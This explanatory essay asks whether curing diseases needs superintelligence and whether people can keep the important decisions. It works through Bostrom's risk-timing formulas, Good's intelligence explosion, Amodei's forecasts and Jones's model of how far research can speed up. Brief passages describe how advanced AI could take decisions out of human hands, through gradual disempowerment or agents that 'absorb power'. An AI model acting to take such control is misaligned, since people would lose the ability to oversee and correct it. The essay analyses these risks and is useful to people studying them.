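# Do open-ended problems need greater machine intelligence, and can people keep the important decisions under advanced AI?

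## What do the two questions ask, and why are they asked together?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are building systems that work across many unrelated fields, and hope to build ones more capable than any person. They publicly cite medical benefits as one reason. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has written that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of curing all disease. According to Transformer, a publication covering the industry, the leading developers assume that problems as hard as cancer require superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work.

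That assumption raises two questions. The first is whether solving problems such as disease requires more capable machines or whether something else is holding back progress. The second is whether people could still make the most important decisions in a world with such machines, and whether they should. A person can answer either question without answering the other, but a single argument links them in public debate. Roughly, the argument is that superintelligence would cure diseases that nothing else will cure in time, so anyone who slows it down causes deaths. People should therefore accept its risks, including the risk of losing control over events.

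### The argument from lives lost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom quantifies this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he writes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, similarly argues that if cures came a year sooner, over 60 million more people would be alive to benefit. The post assumes that AI will outdo the best biomedical scientists at every step of research, which it calls a big assumption. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die of the disease a little later without it.

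His simplest model needs only one line of algebra. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. Suppose too that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

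(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life instead of many centuries, the same formula would put the limit at one third.

The question about intelligence affects the 40 on the right-hand side, which stands for the future without superintelligence. Raising it to 60, to allow for decent progress in ordinary medicine, lowers the limit only slightly, to about 96%. But if ordinary research could also reach 1,400 years in time for people now alive, the limit would fall to zero and no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom's figure therefore depends on the belief that only superintelligence will defeat ageing soon enough.

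Bostrom's calculation barely addresses whether people keep the important decisions. Since *x* is the chance that everyone dies, a future in which people live for fourteen centuries and decide nothing counts as a success. Bostrom does include a weight for quality of life, which a reader who cares about self-government could lower, but halving the value of every year after the launch only reduces the limit on *x* from 97% to 94%.

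For many settings of his fuller models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to highly capable systems and then pausing briefly before full deployment, rather than launching at once. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and in a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that an all-things-considered verdict on timing would have to include other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

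Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply differently. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they grant that such a system could reach cures "far faster", and that delaying it would lead to deaths if superintelligence did not kill those same people. They add that biomedical research can continue without it, with help from more specialised AI.

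### The terms

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated fields. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold does. Writers often use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, and keep "superintelligence" for something far above it. They disagree on where the line falls, and Bostrom declines to draw one.

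An open-ended problem has no fixed method or known endpoint. Curing cancer is an example, since the word "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases and the goal is unsettled. The journalist Demsas (2026) points out in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that a "cure" might mean that the disease can never return, or only that survivors fare as well after five years as people who never had it.

A consequential decision is a choice with large, lasting or hard-to-reverse effects on people, such as going to war or changing a constitution. An AI system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what the people it serves intend. The question about decisions assumes that the systems are aligned, because a powerful system that worked against people would not leave them in charge. Even if every machine does what its users want, people could still lose their influence as AI gradually replaces them in the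 work of society, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

More intelligence is necessary for a cure if no cure will come without it. It is sufficient if it will lead to a cure because nothing else needed is in short supply, and it is useful if it makes the work faster or better. In baking bread, for example, an oven is necessary but not sufficient, since bread also needs flour, while an electric mixer is only useful, since it just saves effort.

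People who argue about AI and medicine often establish one of these claims and then draw conclusions about another. Many critics argue that AI is not sufficient. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AI learned art and language from billions of real examples, while no comparable data exist for human physiology and disease. That may well be right, but superintelligence might still be necessary even if it can't succeed without more data. Enthusiasts tend to show that AI is useful and then speak as if it were necessary. Eric Kelsic, who heads the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, separated the claims when he told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

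The argument that delaying superintelligence loses lives holds only if superintelligence is necessary for finding cures and close to sufficient. If it is not necessary, people can get cures another way. If it is far from sufficient, cures will not arrive soon after it is built, so a year's delay in building it will not cause a year's worth of deaths.

Whether greater machine intelligence is necessary also depends on how soon people want the results. One reader of *The costs of caution*, an essay on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, commented that humanity could eventually have the benefits without AGI by using drugs or other biotechnology to raise human intelligence, though this would take a lot longer. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a leading optimist about AI in biology, makes a claim about speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI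 could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, which implies that human biologists would make the same progress by themselves within about a century. That delay would determine whether a woman who is seventy today is treated at all. The claim that matters in the public argument is therefore that people now alive will not get these cures without more capable machines.

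How capable the AI must be is a separate question, and promises to cure cancer with AI refer to very different machines. Demsas explains that Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold, which speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man who used ChatGPT, a general system already on sale, to find the people and techniques for a personalised vaccine for his dog. Amodei relies on models that train better models until one can solve the problem. Success with a protein tool or a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that medicine needs superintelligence. If anything, it suggests that some of the benefits come sooner, from less capable systems.

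"More intelligence" can mean better thinking, faster thinking or more copies of the same thinker. A long novel can be translated sooner if twenty competent translators divide the chapters, or if one translator works at ten times the usual speed. But a pun that defeats all of them needs a better translator. Research includes both kinds of work, and also steps that can't begin until an earlier one has ended, so extra copies can't do them at the same time. Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines better thinking with more copies, so a person could accept that many copies of a good scientist would speed up biology and still doubt that biology needs a mind far beyond any scientist.

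### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The newest general systems include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out within ten days of one another (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision, finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. Reliability is much lower than those figures may suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published its latest tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,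 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What limits a problem

Whether greater intelligence helps solve a problem depends on what the solver is missing, which is commonly one or more of four things. A crossword takes only thought, since every clue is on the page, so a more intelligent solver finishes sooner.

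Other problems lack data. Even a brilliant mechanic cannot diagnose a rattle that occurs only on the motorway until somebody drives the car there and listens. Much of cancer research also lacks data. A biopsy gives a researcher some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch that cell evolve.

Physical time is a separate limit, because some processes take just as long however skilled the people running them are. Researchers who want to know whether a treatment keeps patients in remission for five years have to wait five years, unless they can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

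Other problems remain unsolved because people disagree. The owners of a block of flats may know how to mend the roof and still quarrel for years over who pays. Setting rules for drug approval and dividing research money raise similar difficulties. More intelligence might help the parties find a better compromise, but they would still have to accept it.

Most real problems combine these limits, and the mix changes over time. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein structures, which looks like a problem of pure thought, only because biologists had already spent decades collecting known structures in a public database. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some limits in the long run, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia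 Javorsky argues that biology's complexity, the quality of the data and poor incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

### Four combinations of answers

Answering each question yes or no gives four possible positions. Few writers address both questions directly, so the writers named below are the closest match for each position, and some fit better than others.

| Do open-ended problems need greater machine intelligence? | Can people keep most consequential decisions? | Nearest holder |
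|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bostrom |
| Yes | No | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| No | Yes | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |
| No | No | Anthony Aguirre |

Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence could "advise us" on decisions of worldwide importance, which would leave the decisions to people. But in the same passage he expects it to steer or stabilise developments that might otherwise go wrong, which is more than advice, and he does not argue that people would go on deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares belong in the second row only if "need" refers to speed, because they think research can continue without superintelligence. Their "no" is also based on their belief that nobody yet knows how to align such a system, so it leaves open what would happen if somebody did.

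Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity. They expect the world outside the laboratory to slow its effects and people to remain in control of it. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build tool AI, which answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals of its own over time. *Keep the Future Human* argues that such tools would bring extraordinary benefits without the danger of systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Superintelligent agents, Aguirre argues, "would absorb power, not grant it". He thinks people cannot keep the important decisions in a world with those agents, but can keep control of their future if they build only tools.

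Only someone in the second row has to choose between cures and control. If the problems do not need greater machine intelligence, people can do without it and few lives will be lost as a result. If people can keep the important decisions, they can have the cures as well. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, has faced this choice herself. She carries a mutation that gives her a roughly one in four chance of breast cancer, and Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" so that people can approach the new world more carefully, even if waiting means losing her fertility.

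## Why do some people think hard problems need a greater intelligence?

### The last invention

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one than people can, and the better one could improve on itself again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, a prediction that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

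Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who repeat the argument often leave this condition out. For example, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) ends its quotation from Good just before the condition.

If Good is right, a machine that outthinks everyone will outthink medical researchers too. But his definition covers only intellectual work. The machine would produce better drug designs, and somebody would still have to test whether the drugs work in patients.

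The explosion also depends on an assumption that isn't part of the definition. Suppose each machine improves on the last by half as much as the one before, so that the gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The total will never pass 20 points. For an explosion, the gains can't keep shrinking like this. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the assumption the proportionality thesis, the claim that a given increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

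Yudkowsky treats this as a question about returns on investment. He borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one. For a mind, *k* would measure how much further improvement each improvement leads to, and it could be well below one. For example, if the gain from research is the natural logarithm of the effort, a thousand units of effort produce about 6.91 units of improvement, and adding that improvement to the effort raises the total gain only to about 6.915.

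The speed of reinvestment matters as much as the return. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour, compounded hourly, multiplies more than six-thousandfold in a year, which is far more than one that grows a hundredfold in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to improve its own software before waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's main evidence that *k* could be high comes from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout the time human intelligence was evolving. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last, later steps should have taken far longer. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky infers that better minds did not get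 steeply harder to make, and he knows of no reason they would start to just above the human level. He admits that this is hard to quantify and that nearly all the impressive evidence comes from one species.

He also thinks that better thinking matters more than extra brain tissue or speed. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If size had been enough, modern humans would probably have evolved from *Australopithecus* much faster.

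A comparison with chimpanzees gives the clearest reason to think that some problems can't be solved without a greater intelligence. Ten million chimpanzees would not develop a vaccine, however long they had. If curing some diseases is as far beyond people as developing vaccines is beyond chimpanzees, hiring more scientists won't help.

But a person who grew up without language or teaching would not develop a vaccine either, because vaccines depend on centuries of written results, instruments and training. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. On his view, much of the gap between apes and people came from the ability to build on what others had learned. People already have that ability, so a more intelligent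 machine could not gain the same advantage over them. Yudkowsky recognises this difficulty. One of the questions he says his theory must answer is how much of the gap came from cleverer individuals and how much from this one-time gain.

The same point leads to a broader objection, that science is the work of institutions rather than lone minds. A machine could surpass every individual scientist and still fall short of all of them working together. Yudkowsky doubts that people combine so well. He cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of thousands who voted on each move. But chess suits his argument because a team can't divide a single move among specialists, as scientists routinely do with their work.

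The objection is weaker against many AI systems than against one, because copies of a good AI scientist could also divide the work, check each other's results and keep records. But they could not supply the other things institutions provide, such as laboratories, patients willing to join a study and permission to treat those patients.

### Is there much room above people?

Chollet has another reason to doubt that greater intelligence would achieve much. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. Efficiency has an upper limit, so he expects improvements to bring smaller gains as minds approach it. Similarly, a boiler that turns 90% of its fuel's energy into useful heat can produce at most a ninth more heat from the same fuel.

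The argument works only if people are already near the limit, since a boiler at 30% efficiency could still more than triple its output. Yudkowsky thinks people are far from it. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and most fail the Wason selection task, a short puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Neither example settles the matter, because people can make up for some weaknesses of their brains with tools such as pocket calculators, without building a greater intelligence.

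The limit probably differs from task to task, and it is close in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast grow tenfold every week, measurements a thousand times more accurate will extend the forecast by only three weeks, and a cleverer forecaster can't do much to change that. But nobody has shown that people are close to the best possible performance at finding a useful idea among millions of published papers. Chollet's claim also has little bearing on speed or numbers, since a million scientists at the optimum would still get through more work than a thousand.

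### A few discoveries that drive the rest

The AI Amodei describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. His case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a mind far beyond any person's. He imagines a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including inventing new methods and telling people or robots which experiments to run. Biologists, he writes, often think of AI as a way to analyse data, and so conclude that it can't help when the data are poor.

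Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. He believes the rate of such discoveries could be at least ten times higher if there were many more talented researchers.

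He reasons from the history of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier: biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money alone can't explain them. He also thinks most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, which would let many copies of an AI pursue them at once. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which is ten times the usual rate.

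This evidence is weakened by other explanations for the same history. A scientist who makes one famous discovery attracts better students and more money, which help with the next one. Part of the delay over CRISPR was time spent on experiments, since microbiologists did not confirm until 2007 that it protects bacteria against viruses. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, but in that case the idea already existed and other scientists failed to support it for years. A more intelligent inventor might have argued for it better, but would still have needed the same people to fund it.

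If major discoveries drive half of all progress in biology and start coming ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, the whole field moves only 5.5 times as fast. To get a tenfold speedup for the whole field, Amodei also relies on the claim that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

He concedes that five factors limit what intelligence can do: missing data, the slow pace of experiments, constraints from people (such as laws and the rules for clinical trials), systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and physical laws (such as the minimum energy that a computation needs). These limits explain why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. More laboratories can run more experiments at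 the same time, but researchers still need a minimum number of rounds to learn from their mistakes.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion. He writes in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will hold progress back. A reader on LessWrong objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. AI may not stop there, but his forecast for biology doesn't depend on it going further.

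### Too much for one person to learn

Amodei also suggests that hundreds of discoveries are waiting for scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones offers a reason why people find this increasingly hard. He points out that each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. As knowledge grows, young researchers must either study for longer or choose a narrower field, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. Jones found signs of all this in American patent records, where inventors over time became older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work together.

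A machine could avoid much of this burden. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch, but a company can train an AI system once on the literature of every field and then copy it. If biology had 100 specialities, there would be 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. A person who had spent decades mastering two specialities would cover only one pair. A team can cover more, but someone must first suspect that those specialists should meet.

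Jones, who has since modelled how AI might speed up research, was writing here about human inventors, and applying his findings to machines is a further step. Much of what a laboratory knows is never published, including most failed experiments and the knack of keeping a difficult cell culture alive. A system that had read everything would still have to learn these things from people or by trial and error. The burden of knowledge is also an argument for breadth. A machine that was merely competent in all 100 specialities, and no better than the leading expert in any of them, could find connections that no person sees.

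### Deaths from delay

People could accept all these arguments and still be content to wait. Bostrom's calculation is meant to show what waiting costs. Besides the simple choice between launching now and never, he models a version in which people can wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes after

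*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or at once if the formula gives a negative number. Rearranging it shows how much risk the model accepts. People should launch as soon as the remaining chance of catastrophe falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. At that level of risk, waiting another year would lower the chance of everyone dying by about two percentage points. Ordinary causes would kill about 2% of the people a successful launch would have saved that year, so the gain and loss cancel.

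In Bostrom's table for this rate of progress, a launch that starts with a 20% risk should wait 8.1 months, and one that starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years. In both cases, humanity would go ahead with a nearly one in five chance of extinction. If safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk a year, the threshold for launching rises to about 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year, the waits of 8.1 months and 9.4 years lengthen to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

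Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would prevent most of the deaths he counts as a reason not to delay it, and he cites Amodei's essay among his sources. But Amodei predicts that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years, which would leave a 30-year-old with 120 more. If Bostrom's simplest model used 120 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 67%.

The result depends just as much on what ordinary medicine can do. If it halved the death rate, the 18.6% threshold would fall to 10%, and a launch that starts with a 50% risk would have to wait about 15 years instead of nine. Bostrom accepts the general point, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time. But he thinks death rates are unlikely to fall far quickly, because new treatments need long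 trials and then time to reach most of the world. He also finds that even a collapse in ordinary mortality lengthens the best pause only modestly with the 3% discount and a burst of safety progress once the system exists.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that anyone who assumes AI could provide immortality, and that nothing else can, has already decided the answer. This is a fair criticism of how people use the calculation. The calculation estimates what superintelligence would be worth if medicine needed it, so it is not evidence that medicine needs superintelligence.

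Bostrom claims less for his model than some of its readers do. He told critics on LessWrong that he would not endorse its moral outlook all things considered, and the paper does not recommend a policy. He notes that nobody controls the timing of AI and that a badly run pause could move the work to less careful developers.

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. The comparison with heart surgery fails because a patient decides about his own operation, but a launch would risk everyone's life at once. People would not even agree on the date. As Bostrom acknowledges, the old or ill have reason to want an early launch, while the young and healthy have time to wait for a safer one.

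## How much can extra intelligence speed up research?

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up for biology. He also suggests studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much faster or better a task goes when whoever or whatever does it becomes somewhat more capable. Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, has built a model to measure these returns. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he calculates how much faster a field would progress if its machines became far more intelligent, or even infinitely so.

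### Research as a list of tasks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks. For a cancer drug, the tasks include finding a mutation that drives the disease, working out what the affected protein does, designing a compound to block it and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget and gives a task to a machine only when the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would.

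How much AI speeds up the work depends partly on the automation share, which is the fraction of tasks that machines perform, and partly on how productive the machines are at those tasks. It also depends on how far weak tasks hold back strong ones. Jones measures this with a parameter, θ (theta), that sets how the tasks average together:

progress is proportional to [average of *r*^θ]^(1/θ),

where *r* is the amount of each task that gets done. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a laboratory could make up for doing hardly any testing with enough brilliant design. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which also gives the average speed of a journey. A traveller who walks two legs of equal length at 4 km/h averages 4 km/h. If a helicopter covered the second leg in no time at all, the average would rise to 8 km/h and could go no higher, because the first leg would take as long as before.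 The further θ falls below zero, the more the weakest task determines the result. At exactly zero there is no ceiling, and progress rises without limit as any one task improves.

When AI improves, research in this model speeds up by a factor of

[λ^(−*b*) × *s* × (1 − *h*(1 − γ))/γ + *h*(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*).

Here γ (gamma) is the automation share before the improvement, and *s* is the share of the research budget spent on machines. The machines become λ (lambda) times as productive. The fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards is *h*, which is 1 if AI takes over none of them and 0 if it takes over all. (Jones writes *h* as ρ, which other economists use for θ.) The exponent *b* is θ/(θ − 1), which equals one half when θ is −1.

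The part before the plus sign represents the machine tasks. It shrinks as the machines improve and grows as they take on more work. The part after the plus sign represents the tasks that people still do. If the machines become infinitely productive, the first part vanishes, and with θ at −1 the speed-up is

1/[*h*(1 − *s*)]².

### From 2.25 times to 225

Jones sets *s* at one third, because wages make up about two thirds of research spending in official statistics. If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do and people keep all of theirs, then *h* is 1 and research speeds up by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

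Even that estimate is generous, since much of the non-wage money pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, infinite intelligence removes one sixth of the total instead of one third, and the speed-up is 1/(5/6)², or 1.44 times.

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in machine productivity. With *s* at one third, research goes about 1.7 times as fast if all the machines become ten times as productive, and about 2.0 times as fast if they become a hundred times as productive. Even with infinitely productive machines, it would go only about 2.2 times as fast.

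Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable machines also do a quarter of today's human tasks, the ceiling is 1/(3/4 × 2/3)², or 4 times. If they do 90% of those tasks, it is 1/(1/10 × 2/3)², or 225 times.

A tenfold speed-up requires *h* × 2/3 to be no more than 1/√10, or about 0.316. People can therefore keep at most 47% of their present tasks, so AI has to take over slightly more than half. If it took over only that minimum, the machines would need to be infinitely productive. Jones, who assumes that machines start with half of all tasks, estimates that they would need to become about 100 times as productive if they took over 60% of the human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%. He concludes that Amodei's country of geniuses, even with an unlimited supply of geniuses, won't make progress ten times as fast if θ is −1 and more than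 half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

The figures of 4 and 225 assume that every machine, including microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive. Jones warns that such multiples are even harder to reach when AI performs only some of the machine tasks. In the table below, the 2.25, 1.44, 4 and 225 are Jones's own calculations, and the other entries follow from his formulas. The last column applies the assumption behind his 1.44 to the other cases.

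| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Ceiling if all machines become infinitely productive | Ceiling if half of today's machine tasks stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No ceiling | 36 times |

If ordinary instruments still do half of the tasks that machines do today, AI has to take over about 78% of human tasks, rather than 53%, to speed up research tenfold.

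The speedup also depends on the field. Jones accepts that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expects a much smaller gain in particle physics or drug development, where experiments make up a large share of the tasks.

Smaller speed-ups would still matter a great deal. Jones takes 1.8% a year as the historical rate of productivity growth. If AI raised it by 44%, to 2.6%, living standards would be nearly 50 times today's level after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

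### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use the same arithmetic under the name of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a program's running time becomes *k* times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*].

Suppose a program takes three hours to run, and a new processor can speed up only one hour of that work. Even if that hour becomes instant, the other two remain, so the program runs at most 1.5 times as fast.

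Jones gets 2.25 rather than 1.5 for the same one-third share because a laboratory can move its money. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend that third of its budget on the human tasks, giving them 1.5 times as much funding. Multiplying this gain by the original 1.5 gives 2.25.

This makes the model overestimate the speed-up for work that takes a fixed amount of time. Two teams can screen twice as many compounds in a month as one team can, but extra nurses can't shorten a five-year trial. If extra money could not speed up any of the remaining tasks, only Amdahl's part of the gain would be left, and Jones's ceilings of 2.25, 4 and 225 would fall to 1.5, 2 and 15. A tenfold speed-up would then need AI to take over 85% of human tasks. In real laboratories, extra money can speed up some of the remaining tasks but not all of them.

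Jones points out that the averaging can happen twice, first across the steps within a field of research and then across fields. A person's health depends on many organs, and the failure of one can be fatal. Living much longer would therefore require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, and research on each has its own slow steps. If research on only one of them sped up tenfold, people would still die of the others.

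### Is θ really −1?

These results depend heavily on θ. If θ were −0.5, infinitely capable machines doing only their present tasks would speed up research by 3.4 times instead of 2.25, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over only 30% of human tasks. If θ were −0.2, such machines could speed up research about 11 times without taking over any human tasks. If θ were −2, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 68% of human tasks.

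The value of −1 comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, based on how results changed with the people who took part. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

Jones acknowledges that the study looked at differences between people, not machines, though he thinks the same analytic principles apply. The study is good evidence that strong contributors cannot fully make up for weak ones, but much weaker evidence about what happens when half of the tasks become a million times faster, because no two colleagues differ by that much. It also doesn't show that a drug designer and a clinical trial depend on each other in the same way as two scientists on a team. The median hides differences between fields, so an estimate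 for cancer research would need that field's own value.

Jones gives two other arguments for a low θ. The first is that research often fails completely if any one part of it fails. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he compares this to a rocket that has every part except the engine. He adds that exams don't reveal this weakness in AI because an exam score is an ordinary average. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time has only about a 36% chance of completing fifty steps without a mistake. But the fact that research depends on every part shows only that θ is zero or below, and at zero there is no ceiling on how much extra intelligence can speed up research.

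His other argument is historical. Statistical software can do in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not obviously advanced ten times as fast since the software arrived. Over about fifty years, the computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of around 10^17, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. AlphaFold made one step of drug design vastly faster, but not the whole process.

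These examples show that a huge improvement in one task can have a small overall effect. They are weak evidence about θ, since the effect would also be small if the task were a small part of the work. Suppose that calculation had made up 5% of the cost of economic research. Free and instant calculation would then speed up the field by 11% if θ were −1 and by 36% if it were −0.2, but nobody measures progress in economics well enough to tell the two apart.

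*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula in which θ is effectively zero. The formula multiplies cognitive labour raised to the power 0.7 by the other inputs raised to the power 0.3. With the other inputs fixed, a thousand times as much thinking produces about 126 times as much research effort, a million times as much produces about 16,000 times, and research effort can keep growing without limit. The 0.7 comes from figures that put labour at about 70% of American research spending, almost the same share that Jones uses. But Jones's first examples treat that labour as the part of research that AI has not taken over, while this paper treats it as the part that AI can multiply. The two forecasts therefore disagree both about θ and about which human tasks machines can do.

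### When physical inputs are fixed

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu reach a conclusion similar to Jones's through a different argument. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), they divide the economy into a physical part and an intelligence part. The physical part contains effectors, their term for things that change the world directly, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence helps people use effectors with less waste. Once nothing is wasted, more intelligence adds nothing. They call this intelligence saturation.

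Their formula for total output is

*Y* = [τ*P*^θ + (1 − τ)*I*^θ]^(1/θ),

where *P* is physical output, *I* is the output of the intelligence sector and τ (tau) is the weight on the physical part. If θ is below zero and *I* grows without limit, output approaches τ^(1/θ) × *P*. With equal weights and θ at −1, that is twice *P*. Only a larger *P* can raise it further.

Kording and Marinescu model wages and output across the economy, so their result applies to research only by analogy. The analogy is close for laboratory science, because someone who knew exactly which experiment to run would still need physical resources such as pipettes, incubators and hospital wards to run it.

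The evidence that intelligence saturates is mixed. Information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power grew exponentially. This is consistent with saturation, but computers may also have added little because they could do only a small share of the tasks. A study of gifted children turned away two future Nobel prizewinners because their IQs were too low, but IQ tests may simply miss some of what makes a good scientist. In a 2024 American survey, generative AI saved its users 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. Those workers had chatbots that helped with parts of their jobs, so the survey is weak evidence about systems that could do a whole job.

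### What the models leave out

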